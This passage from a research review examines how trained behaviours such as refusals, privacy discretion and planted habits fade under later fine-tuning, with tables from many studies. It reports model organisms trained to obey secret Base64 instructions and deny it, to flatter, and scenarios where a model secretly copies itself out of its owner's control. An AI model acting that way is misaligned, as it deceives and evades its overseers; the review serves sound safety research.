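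A third round of training on a random 5% of the safety examples (a little over 100 for ToxiGen or BBQ) brought accuracy back nearly to its earlier level.

### Mathematics, medicine and law

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tested newer chat models on narrower tasks. As a baseline for their own protective method, they trained adapters on GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and OpenOrca (general instructions), then tested refusals with three sets of harmful requests.

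In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council also trained adapters on GSM8K. They kept the version of each model that did best on the task, as a practitioner would, and tested it on 1,840 unsafe requests. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three small models on medical, legal and financial data and tested them on 200 harmful requests.

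| Source | Model | Later data | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asif and Amiri | Gemma-2-2B | Mathematics | not reported | 39–46% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 7% | 34–39% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 7% | 33–38% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 6.8% | 7.0% |
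| Paramkusham | Gemma-2-2B | Medicine | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2-2B | Law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Paramkusham | Llama-3.2-1B | Medicine | 8.5% | 13.3% |

(The 7% starting rate for Llama comes from a different experiment by Asif and Amiri on the same model.)

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B after mathematics training are hard to reconcile, and one likely reason is that the two groups defined unsafe answers differently. In Asif and Amiri's tables, the unsafe-answer rate and the refusal rate always add up to 100%, so any reply that is not a refusal counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, which can classify a reply as safe if it engages with the request but contains nothing dangerous. For models trained on Alpaca, they also used a grader based only on compliance, which generally gave higher unsafe-answer rates than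 Llama Guard did.

The results also depend on which requests are used to test the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used requests from four benchmarks. After training, the mathematics-trained Llama gave harmful answers much less often than it originally had on one benchmark, but more often on another. Training time may also have affected the results, since harmful answers in their runs tended to increase during the first pass or two through the data and then decline.

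The smaller losses look better supported, at least for adapters trained on a narrow task. Across the six combinations of field and safety-trained model that Paramkusham tested with unaltered data, the unsafe-answer rate rose by 3.8 points on average. Neither Paramkusham nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues were proposing a new method that would look better against a weak baseline. Asif and Amiri's Llama also had oddly similar rates after training on mathematics, medicine and general instructions, within two points of each other on each set of requests. Still, nobody has compared the two set-ups directly, so the larger losses remain possible.

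Grading errors can make a model look much less safe after training than it is. Paramkusham first reported that legal training had raised the unsafe-answer rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 13% to 70%. The grading program searched for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals when the retrained model started using curly ones. With the error fixed, legal training raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.2%.

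When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science questions with one-letter answers, its apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. But the model was now replying to many dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard judged many of these replies unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but a different one from weakened safety behaviour.

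### Private information

Standard safety tests mostly check whether a model will help with something harmful. An assistant with access to a person's email or medical records also has to judge what it may share, and with whom. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that this judgement can weaken while refusals appear intact.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 examples from each of several harmless datasets. They measured discretion with PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which the model sees a user's details and chooses whether to share them. Training on emotionally supportive conversations lowered the two models' scores by 24% and 20% of their starting values, and training on customer-support conversations lowered them by 17% and 19%. Mathematics training made almost no difference (1.7%).

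After the supportive and customer-support training, scores on AgentHarm, a test of openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Scores on commonsense questions held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only these scores would have noticed nothing wrong.

The supportive conversations rewarded attention to personal details, though they contained no breaches of privacy. Goel and colleagues tested this explanation with 3,000 invented office tasks, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply the assistant looked through emails and files without asking, and in the other it asked the user first. Models trained to look without asking lost 70% of their PrivacyLens score on average, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%.

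This looks more like a newly learned behaviour than decay. GPT-4o-mini was almost always wrong, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to tell when to share and when to withhold might guess, and would then be right about half the time. Using personal information freely was appropriate in the office examples, and the model seems to have generalised this to situations where it was inappropriate.

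The explanation is less obvious for computer code. Training on programs that print their internal variables, a common way to find errors, lowered PrivacyLens scores by 19% and 20%. Goel and colleagues suggest the models learned to treat any information available to them as fit to display. They did not test this directly, and their experiments do not show how much of the models' original discretion came from fine-tuning.

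### One preference after another

Developers may also train a model on several preferences in turn, for example first to be harmless and then to be helpful. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DPO. They tracked how far training had widened the model's preference for the better answer in each pair:

margin = β × [(log p_now(better) − log p_now(worse)) − (log p_start(better) − log p_start(worse))]

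The constant β only sets the scale. The margin is zero for the starting model, so retention is the margin after the second stage divided by the margin after the first. The table gives retention for all eight orderings. The preference pairs came from the collections in brackets.

| First preference, then second | Margin after first stage | Margin after second stage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 | 0.707 | 0.76 |
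| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 | 0.228 | 0.31 |
| Verbose, then coherent (HelpSteer2) | 4.048 | 3.776 | 0.93 |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 0.925 | 0.720 | 0.78 |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 | 16.930 | 1.20 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 | 1.230 | 1.98 |
| Instruction-following, then honest (UltraFeedback) | 8.195 | 15.114 | 1.84 |
| Honest, then instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 5.331 | 13.114 | 2.46 |

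With the HH-RLHF data, the harmlessness preference weakened less than the helpfulness preference. The harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training, while the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training. The PKU-SafeRLHF data produced a much stronger harmlessness preference, and later helpfulness training strengthened it further.

The average margin can mislead. In the sixth row, the helpfulness margin nearly doubled, but the share of answer pairs on which the model beat its starting point fell from 67% to 57%. A share of 50% means no effect, so retention by this measure was only 0.43.

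Some of the loss on HH-RLHF reflects a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for harmlessness alone pushed the helpfulness margin below zero, to −0.508, and training for helpfulness alone pushed the harmlessness margin to −0.362. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that direct opposition was the main cause, because the weight changes for the two aims were almost at right angles. That is not strong evidence, since unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles when there are 84 million trainable weights. Their results also come from scoring stored answers, so they do not measure how often the model would have refused a harmful request in conversation.

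### Are refusals more fragile than instruction-following?

There is no good evidence that refusals weaken more than other fine-tuned behaviours. Llama 3.1 8B allows a rough comparison. It kept 0.75 of its gain on IFEval, a test of instruction following, when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained it on news. For refusals after mathematics training, Asif and Amiri's figures imply a retention of at most 0.71, while those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues allow up to 0.98. The instruction-following figure lies between these two upper limits, which differ because the researchers trained and tested the model differently.

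In the worst cases, however, instruction-following has weakened more than refusal. Training on plain documents has pushed instruction-following below the level of the base model, while no model described here that had refused most harmful requests answered more than half of them after plain task training. Harmless training can even increase refusals, as it did when Abro and Tahir trained a small Qwen model on encyclopedia questions. But the instruction-following losses came from training on documents, and the refusal results came from training on tasks. Developers may also have given the two behaviours different amounts of original training, which could affect how long each lasts.

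Researchers test refusals more severely than instruction following. Some refusal prompts are worded to get around a model's safeguards, whereas IFEval's prompts are plain, harmless requests. In Asif and Amiri's tests, models gave unsafe answers 5 to 7 percentage points more often on JailbreakBench, which includes jailbreak prompts, than on DirectHarm4, whose requests are more direct. Models also refuse almost all harmful requests before the later training, so a modest loss looks enormous as a ratio of unsafe-answer rates. Harder tests are reasonable because one dangerous answer can matter more than many missed word limits, but they make refusals look more fragile than they would if we compared how much of each behaviour remained.

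Refusals may still have a weakness of their own. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes their loss to damage in the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal. Alternatively, any behaviour that requires a model to hold something back may be vulnerable when the later training examples never hold anything back. That would explain why refusals weakened after training on Alpaca, "can't answer" after science questions, and discretion after customer support. It would not explain why mathematics training, in which the model also answers every question, hardly affected discretion.

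## How fast does a behaviour fade as later training goes on?

In most of the curves that researchers have measured, the behaviour fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The time scale varies widely. One narrow habit in a model with 70 billion weights almost disappeared after 500 unrelated examples, while the Llama 3 chat model that Jindal and colleagues trained on news kept more than half of its instruction-following gain after a billion tokens. A short calculation shows why unrelated training does any damage, and why the damage may slow down.

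### What one training step does to an old behaviour

Let L_A be the loss on the old behaviour, which is low when the model behaves as its original training taught it. The gradient g_A is the slope of that loss at the current weights, and the curvature H_A describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Later training takes a step of size *h* against the gradient g_B of the new task. The old loss then changes by about

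−*h* (g_A · g_B) + (*h*² ÷ 2) (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B)

The first term depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. If they do, the step also improves the old behaviour. In opposing training they point in opposite directions, so the step damages the old behaviour directly. In unrelated training the first term is close to zero, partly because unrelated directions among billions of weights are nearly always close to perpendicular. The old gradient is also almost zero by the end of the original training, because that training ends near a minimum of the old loss (*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, 2020).

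The second term remains. From a minimum, the step can only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged. The size of the rise depends on how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the step.

Suppose a model has just two weights and sits at the minimum of its old loss, which has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The new task's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the step size is 0.1. The first term is zero, and the second is

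(0.1² ÷ 2) × (100 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.4²) = 0.005 × 9.16 ≈ 0.046

Nearly all of this comes from the first weight, although it moved less than the second. A gradient of the same length along the second weight alone would have added only 0.001.

### Why the damage can slow down

After the first step the model is no longer at the minimum, so it is easier to work with the total movement of the weights, as Ung and colleagues did. The old loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. If the new task's gradient never changed, 20 steps in the example would raise the old loss by 18.3, which is 400 times the increase from one step.

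In practice the gradient tends to shrink as the model learns the new task. If each gradient is 20% smaller than the last, the old loss rises like this:

| Steps | Rise in the old loss |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.52 |
| 6–10 | 0.39 |
| 11–15 | 0.15 |
| 16–20 | 0.05 |

The damage per step grows until the fourth step and then declines. The total never exceeds about 1.15, because the weights soon stop moving.

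The formula simplifies real training, where gradients change direction and random differences between batches keep the weights moving even after the model has learned the task. It also holds only while the weights stay close to their starting point, as *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) states. But the general pattern agrees with an analysis in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026). In that analysis, with a constant learning rate, the upper limit on the damage from each step is largest while the loss on the new task is high, usually early in training.

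### Why the damage is not negligible

This explanation is incomplete. Trained networks usually have only a few sharply curved directions and many flat ones, so a step in a random direction would mostly miss the sharp ones and do almost no harm.

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that real training steps move along the sharp directions far more than random steps would. Their experiments mostly used image classifiers trained on one group of pictures and then another. Nearly 10% of the new task's movement (measured by squared length) lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, and it caused about a thousand times as much damage as random steps of the same length would. Averaged over five runs, the first term of the formula explained little of the rise in the old loss, and sometimes predicted an improvement.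 The second term matched the rise well at the start of training, then fell short of it.

Peng and colleagues trace this to the weights learned on the old task. Training produces layers in which a few patterns dominate, and the signals for any later task pass through the same layers. The new gradients therefore concentrate in the directions that matter most to the old task. The effect persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot be the whole cause. The proof covers only the first step of new training, in simplified networks without non-linear parts.

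The evidence for language models is less direct. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested the idea that harmless data weaken refusals because a few examples have gradients that conflict with safety. Refusals weakened by a similar amount without such examples, so gradient conflict can cause the loss but isn't necessary for it.

### A prediction of a slow start

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive a different early curve for safety behaviours. They assume that the new task's first steps avoid the sharp directions almost completely. The new task's own loss is curved too, however, so its gradient turns as training proceeds, and the path can bend into the sharp directions. After training time *t*, the movement into them (weighted by their sharpness) is at least about γ*t*² ÷ 2, where γ measures how strongly the path bends. Since the damage is half the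 square of that movement, it is at least about

½ × (γ*t*² ÷ 2)² = γ²*t*⁴ ÷ 8

Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by 16, so a developer who saw almost no change in the first few steps could badly underestimate the damage in the next few.

Nobody has confirmed the fourth-power curve. Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory on two small chat models but did not track the damage over time. They calculated how far training on each of seven datasets moved the weights in safety-sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, except for one selection of Alpaca examples, but it did not separate them when the models were trained with adapters.

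The assumption that later training initially avoids sharp directions is also doubtful, because Peng and colleagues found movement along them from the first step in image classifiers. If language models behave the same way, early damage grows with the square of training time instead of the fourth power. Both predictions cover only the start of later training, so the damage could still slow down afterwards.

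### A formula for forgetting

The best-known attempt to fit a curve to forgetting is Kalajdzievski's *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024). It used Llama 2 7B chat, adapters of six sizes, and two kinds of later data, the OpenOrca instructions and 100 news articles from September 2023. Each run lasted 260 steps, with 32 examples per step.

The measure of forgetting compares the model with its earlier self. At each point in a set of Wikipedia articles, Kalajdzievski took the next token that the original chat model thought most likely and recorded how much probability the retrained model gave it. Forgetting *F* is the average of −log p for those tokens. With *P* trained weights and *N* steps, the fitted law is

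*F* = *s* − *c* × [(*a* ÷ *P*)^α + (*b* ÷ *N*)^β]^ρ

| Constant | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.986 | 1.085 |
| *c* | 0.00347 | 0.00297 |
| *a* | 388,000 | 11,000 |
| *b* | 23.6 | 97.8 |
| α | 0.0351 | 0.0458 |
| β | 0.1468 | 0.1044 |
| ρ | 7.69 | 7.60 |

(Here *s* and *c* each combine several constants that the paper lists separately.)

For the smallest adapter, which has about 20 million weights, the OpenOrca formula gives 0.71 after 50 steps, 0.80 after 100, 0.86 after 200 and 0.87 after 260. Forgetting rose by 0.09 in the 50 steps after step 50, and by only 0.06 in the next 100. The news formula has the same shape, rising from 0.85 at step 50 to 0.97 at step 260. Adapter size mattered much less than the number of steps. The largest adapter had 32 times as many weights, yet its forgetting on OpenOrca after 260 steps was only about 0.92. (An appendix gives the smallest adapter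 640 million weights, which is the count for the largest.)

Forgetting also followed the loss on the new task in an almost straight line:

- OpenOrca: *F* = 2.05 − 1.73 × new-task loss
- News: *F* = 3.13 − 1.06 × new-task loss

These lines explain 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation, so forgetting seems to slow down because learning does, as in the two-weight example. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early cannot avoid forgetting, because it also reduces the new learning. The relationship was much weaker when Kalajdzievski tried other ways of training on OpenOrca, such as updating only the top three layers. The line then explained just 19% of the variation, while the law based on weights and steps still explained 87%.

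The law is of little use for the first moments of later training. Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps, when the learning rate was warming up, and the formula falls towards minus infinity as *N* approaches zero. Those 50 steps covered 1,600 examples, more than enough to remove some trained behaviours. Kalajdzievski also ran each combination of adapter size and dataset only once, so the close fit does not show how much the curve would vary between repeated runs.

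The law also describes only how well a model predicts encyclopedia text, an ability that comes mostly from pretraining. Kalajdzievski checked refusals only at the end, by reading answers to 50 harmful requests. In the published examples, each request came with the opening words of a compliant answer, which may be why even the original model refused only 32. The model trained on news refused 24, a quarter fewer than the original, and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16, half as many as the original. Neither refused anything that the original had answered.

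By the encyclopedia measure, news training caused more forgetting than OpenOrca (0.97 against 0.87), but it removed half as many refusals, the opposite of what the law would suggest. Fifty requests are too few for an exact comparison, but they are enough to show that the law is a poor guide to how fast refusals fade.

### Loss on earlier tasks, phase by phase

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, come closer to measuring fine-tuned skills. They taught Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 15 language tasks in a row and tracked the loss on earlier tasks while it learned the next. Averaged over the last ten tasks, the old loss rose at these rates:

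| Steps on the new task | Rise in old loss per step |
|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 |
| 180–240 | 0.0005 |
| 240–300 | 0.0003 |

Multiplying out the rates gives a total rise in the old loss of about 0.35, with 69% of it in the first 120 steps. The final rate was less than a seventh of the initial rate.

Feng and colleagues also recorded how far each step moved the weights. The movements were large at the start of each task and then shrank, which supports the gradient explanation, although a falling learning rate would have the same effect. They became large again when the next task began. Slow fading at the end of one round of training is therefore not evidence that the behaviour has become resistant, and several short rounds on different tasks might do more damage than one long round of the same total length.

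Feng and colleagues compare this curve with human forgetting, which is also fast at first. The comparison is limited, because people forget as time passes, while a model changes only when it is trained.

Scores for the behaviours themselves follow a less regular pattern. In the news experiment by Jindal and colleagues, more than half of the drop in the IFEval score came in the first tenth of training, but the score fell faster in the second half than it had just before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common early in training, then less common later. Both measures changed quickly at first, but neither moved steadily towards a final level.

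### Is there a floor?

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that a language model's memory of a text did not fall below a certain level as training continued. They trained models on Wikipedia articles, paused to train them once on a batch of unseen articles, and then resumed the normal training. They counted a token as memorised if the model's top prediction for it was correct.

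In a model with 2.7 billion weights, the memorised share fell quickly and then levelled off. It changed by around one percentage point per pass during the first three passes through the normal data, and by around a tenth of a point at most during the last three. In a smaller model, inserting the articles earlier or later in training made almost no difference to the level at which the share settled. Showing the articles several times raised that level by around one percentage point.

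The floor is weaker evidence of lasting memory than it seems, because part of it reflects general language skill. The later data came from the same source as the special batch, so the model kept training on the same kind of text. A model that had never been trained on those articles would also predict many of their words correctly, because it would have learned English and the style of Wikipedia.

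The text kept fading even after the memorised share had levelled off. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was still rising. The model's top choices were the same, but it was becoming less confident in them.

Behavioural tests can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, always gives the more likely reply, and its probability of refusing falls steadily from 90% to 60% and then to 45%. Its measured refusal rate stays at 100% until the probability falls below 50%, then drops to zero. The measured rate falls more smoothly in models that sample their replies at random.

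### A hidden habit that vanished after 500 examples

The fastest measured loss of a trained behaviour comes from research on "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately plant a fault to test whether auditing methods can find it. In June 2026, three researchers reported that ordinary training could remove the fault.

Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey secret instructions, such as one to answer in Polish, and to deny afterwards that it had followed any. Each instruction appeared inside special tags in the prompt, written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and other characters. The original training used 43,000 examples with a secret instruction, 5,000 denials and a large amount of ordinary chat from the Alpaca collection.

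The finished model followed 81.8% of the 176 secret instructions it was tested on. The researchers then trained it further on Alpaca examples alone. After 500 examples it followed 8.0%, and it had not recovered after 4,000. At Kalajdzievski's batch size, 500 examples would take 16 steps.

The researchers did not test the model before it had trained on 500 examples, so nobody knows whether the behaviour faded gradually or failed suddenly. Unfamiliar data probably did not cause the change, since the original training included Alpaca chat. The Alpaca examples also contained no secret instructions, so this is a clear case of unrelated training.

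The researchers also tried two datasets designed to make models more honest about their own answers. Training on these datasets works against the denials but not against obeying the instructions. The table also includes two other trained habits that one of the researchers tested in reply to comments.

| Trained behaviour | Model | Later training | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
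| Obeying secret instructions | Llama-3.3-70B | 500 Alpaca examples | 81.8% | 8.0% | 0.10 |
| Obeying secret instructions | Llama-3.3-70B | 770 examples of admitting errors | 81.3% | 8.0% | 0.10 |
| Obeying secret instructions | Llama-3.3-70B | 4,000 general honesty examples | 81.8% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Flattery | not stated | Examples of admitting errors | 88% | 0% | 0.00 |
| False belief about a singer | A 35-billion-weight Qwen model | Alpaca examples | 77% | 29% | 0.38 |

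The share left equals retention if the model never showed the behaviour before its original training, but the researchers give no score from before that training. They also report no repeat runs, so all these results seem to rest on single runs. The drop from 82% to 8% is too large to be due to chance in the test questions. The flattery result comes from only 25 questions and the belief result from 48.

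Larger adapters did not prevent the loss. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers varied the adapter's rank, which sets its size, from 8 to 256 in the original and later training together. Larger adapters seemed to learn the secret habit better, but the habit collapsed at every size after the training on admitting errors. With the largest adapter, the model also reported secret instructions on 53% of prompts that contained none.

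In another test, they merged the first adapter into the model's main weights and then trained a new one on top. Obedience still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%, so storing the behaviour in a separate adapter was not what made it fade.

One possible explanation was that the model had only lost its ability to decode Base64. To check this, the researchers trained a model never to say "smile", then trained it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. It broke the rule in 175 of 200 tests (87.5%) designed to draw out the word. This suggests that decoding was not the only problem, but we can't calculate retention without a failure rate from before the Alpaca training.

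The false belief was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. The figure for the negated form of the claim fell similarly, from 75% to 31%. The belief lasted better than the secret habit, which fits one commenter's prediction that changes to existing knowledge would be more durable than new habits. But this is not a fair test, because the belief and the habit were in different models with different kinds of training.

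### Do narrow habits fade faster?

Later training often partly reinforces broad behaviours. Every Alpaca example pairs a request with an answer that fulfils it, so training on Alpaca gives the model some practice at following instructions. In the step formula, g_A and g_B then point partly in the same direction, and the first term offsets some of the damage. Examples of a rule about tagged secret instructions never come up again in later training, so nothing offsets the damage to that rule.

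Narrow habits may also depend on several steps all working. To carry out a secret instruction, the model has to detect the tags, decode the text, prioritise it over the visible request and follow it. If each of these four steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works 81% of the time. If each falls to 53%, the chain works only 8% of the time. A moderate decline in every step would then look like a near-total loss of the habit.

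A third possible cause is that the original training was repetitive. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites earlier findings that models forget facts faster after training on identical text than after training on several wordings of the same facts. Edited facts also survived later fine-tuning better if the training had included paraphrases of them. It is unclear how far this applies to the secret habit, which the model learned from 43,000 examples.

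Broad behaviours can also disappear, however. Flattery appeared in 22 of 25 replies before the later training and in none afterwards. The later examples were plain and often very short, so each one taught the model a style that conflicted with flattery. Later training often includes examples relevant to a broad behaviour, and these can contradict it as easily as reinforce it. The flattery result is therefore closer to opposing training than to decay.

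de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, report a broader behaviour that also faded badly. They were partly following up the work on secret instructions. Their starting point was a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make it less self-interested. They measured how often it chose murder or secretly copied itself out of its owner's control in invented scenarios. Then they trained it on generic requests that Qwen3-32B had answered itself.

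At its worst point, the model retained only 12% of its improvement. A second version, which was also midtrained on documents about the philosophy, retained 61% at its worst point. Each curve comes from a single run. Meanwhile, the models' scores on a graduate-level science test recovered, so a developer who watched only that test would have thought the later training was helping.

This result also weakens another explanation for the loss of the secret habit. A commenter had suggested that Alpaca's answers, which another model wrote, force large changes in the weights, and that answers written by the model itself might do less harm. de la Fuente and Conmy used the model's own kind of answers and still saw nearly all the effect disappear in one version. The philosophy may have lasted better in ordinary conversation than in the scenarios, which were far from the original examples. Nobody has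 trained a narrow and a broad behaviour into the same model, to the same strength, and compared how fast they fade.

### Some of the fading may be a general drift

A curve can also fall for reasons unrelated to the original training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several methods for making models less easily swayed by cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless instruction training, the models became easier to sway again. Gemma-based models apparently lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement, depending on the method.

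But the original model, which never had the consistency training, also became easier to sway after the same 125 steps. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the loss for every Gemma method was too small to distinguish from the variation between repeat runs. On Llama, the largest remaining loss was 16%, which could also have been due to chance.

To separate the two effects, researchers can give the same later training to a model that never learned the behaviour:

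adjusted retention = (trained model after − untrained model after) ÷ (trained model before − untrained model before)

Suppose the original training cuts a fault from 60% to 20%, and later training raises it to 30%. Ordinary retention is (30 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60) = 0.75. If the same later training raises the fault from 60% to 70% in a model that never had the original training, adjusted retention is (30 − 70) ÷ (20 − 60) = 1, meaning the original effect is fully intact. The correction would probably change little for the secret instructions, since a model that was never trained on them is unlikely to obey many of them. It could matter a lot for refusals, because harmless training may change how a model treats harmful requests whether or not it had safety training.

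## Does more or earlier original training make a behaviour last longer?

More original training probably helps a behaviour survive unrelated later training, but few experiments have tested this. In one study, tripling the number of safety examples more than halved the share of harmful requests that a model answered after it was later trained on mathematics. In the best-known paper on the question, models that had learned a behaviour more thoroughly lost it faster, but the later training opposed the behaviour, which explains part of the disagreement. The effect of starting earlier is harder to judge, because researchers who started training a behaviour earlier usually also trained it more.

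### The argument for elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic". On their account, any further training tends to pull a fine-tuned model back towards what it learned in pretraining, and a more deeply aligned model returns faster. (Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.)

The argument relies on a known link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a text therefore also trains it to compress that text.

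Ji and colleagues treat the whole of a model's training as the compression of one pooled collection with three parts: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and the later data D₃, which is smaller still. They picture each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences with a probability on every branch. A larger model can capture more layers of the tree. In the pooled tree, each branch's probability is an average weighted by the size of the datasets:

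p_pooled = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The central theorem compares how quickly the model's fit to the first two datasets changes as the third one grows:

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| ÷ |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁

Suppose a developer used 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 1 billion for alignment. Because the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the looser spring stretches further. Each spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset.

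The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as the main theoretical limitation, but other features of the argument seem to be more serious limitations.

The theorem does not account for the order of training. It applies to a model that learns all three datasets together, whereas developers train on one after another. If the pooled formula held for a real chat model, the alignment data in the example would have a weight of about one in 10,000 wherever it disagreed with the pretraining data, and fine-tuning would hardly change the model. Fine-tuning works in practice because the model trains on the alignment data last.

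The paper's sign convention is also confusing. Ji and colleagues subtract the compression rate from a constant and treat a rise in the result as a worse fit. But a lower compression rate means better compression, so a rise should mean a better fit.

The theorem compares alignment data with pretraining data, not large amounts of alignment data with small amounts. The spring picture suggests that more alignment data would help, because a stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. The claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster therefore depends on the experiments.

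### What the elasticity experiments tested

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model is easier to move backwards along its training path than forwards. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later versions on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap varied from large in some cases (0.159 against 0.202) to tiny in others (0.1719 against 0.1721).

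This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the loss depends on how predictable the answers are as well as on how easily the model changes. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, any model trained on those answers would have a lower loss.

In the second experiment, which addresses durability more directly, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a "positive" behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one version, the models learned to write favourable film reviews and then unfavourable ones. In the other, they learned to give safe answers and then unsafe ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the negative training. The decline was steep at the start and then levelled off.

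A behaviour can fall faster without being more fragile, if training had raised it further. Suppose a base model writes favourable reviews 50% of the time, light training raises this to 70%, and heavy training raises it to 90%. If later training removes half of each gain, the scores fall to 60% and 70%. The heavily trained model has lost twice as many points, but retention is 0.5 in both cases. A higher starting point alone cannot explain why the more heavily trained models finished lower, so that result is better evidence of fragility.

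Opposing examples also have a stronger effect on a heavily trained model. In standard fine-tuning, an example raises the model's score for the target token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the target is the first word of an unfavourable review, the increase is about twice as large for a heavily trained model that gives the word a probability of 1% as for a lightly trained model that gives it 50% (0.99 against 0.5). This could explain the steep early fall, though not why the heavily trained models finished below the others. It would not apply in the same way to unrelated training, since the answer to an algebra problem is not an alternative to a favourable review.

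Ji and colleagues then looked at model size and the amount of pretraining:

- **Size:** They repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Larger models fell faster at first and more slowly later. A 72-billion-weight model also showed the pattern.
- **Pretraining:** They used versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The versions with more pretraining fell faster at first. A further test on versions saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens gave the same result.

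Both cases have a simpler explanation. When the new examples contradict the old behaviour, learning the new task is the same event as losing the old behaviour. Larger or better-pretrained models may learn more from each example, which would make them seem to forget faster. With an unrelated task, researchers could measure learning and forgetting with separate tests.

The theorem provides little support for these results. It makes no prediction about model size. It does predict that raising pretraining from 2 to 3 trillion tokens would increase the ratio between the two rates of change by 50%, but the experiment didn't test this because it measured only the fine-tuned behaviour, not the fit to the pretraining data.

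The basic pattern also held when Ji and colleagues used DPO for the negative training, and when they reversed the order, training the unfavourable style first and the favourable one second. The reversed-order result suggests that the effect does not depend on whether a behaviour is good or bad.

But all of these experiments on lost behaviour used opposing training. The theorem assumes that the later data is independent of the alignment data, which fits unrelated training better, but Ji and colleagues did not test unrelated training.

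### More safety examples, then mathematics

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to give Llama-2-7B four different amounts of safety training, from 22,500 to 65,600 preference pairs. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The version with the least safety training answered 33% of them, and the version with the most answered 15%.

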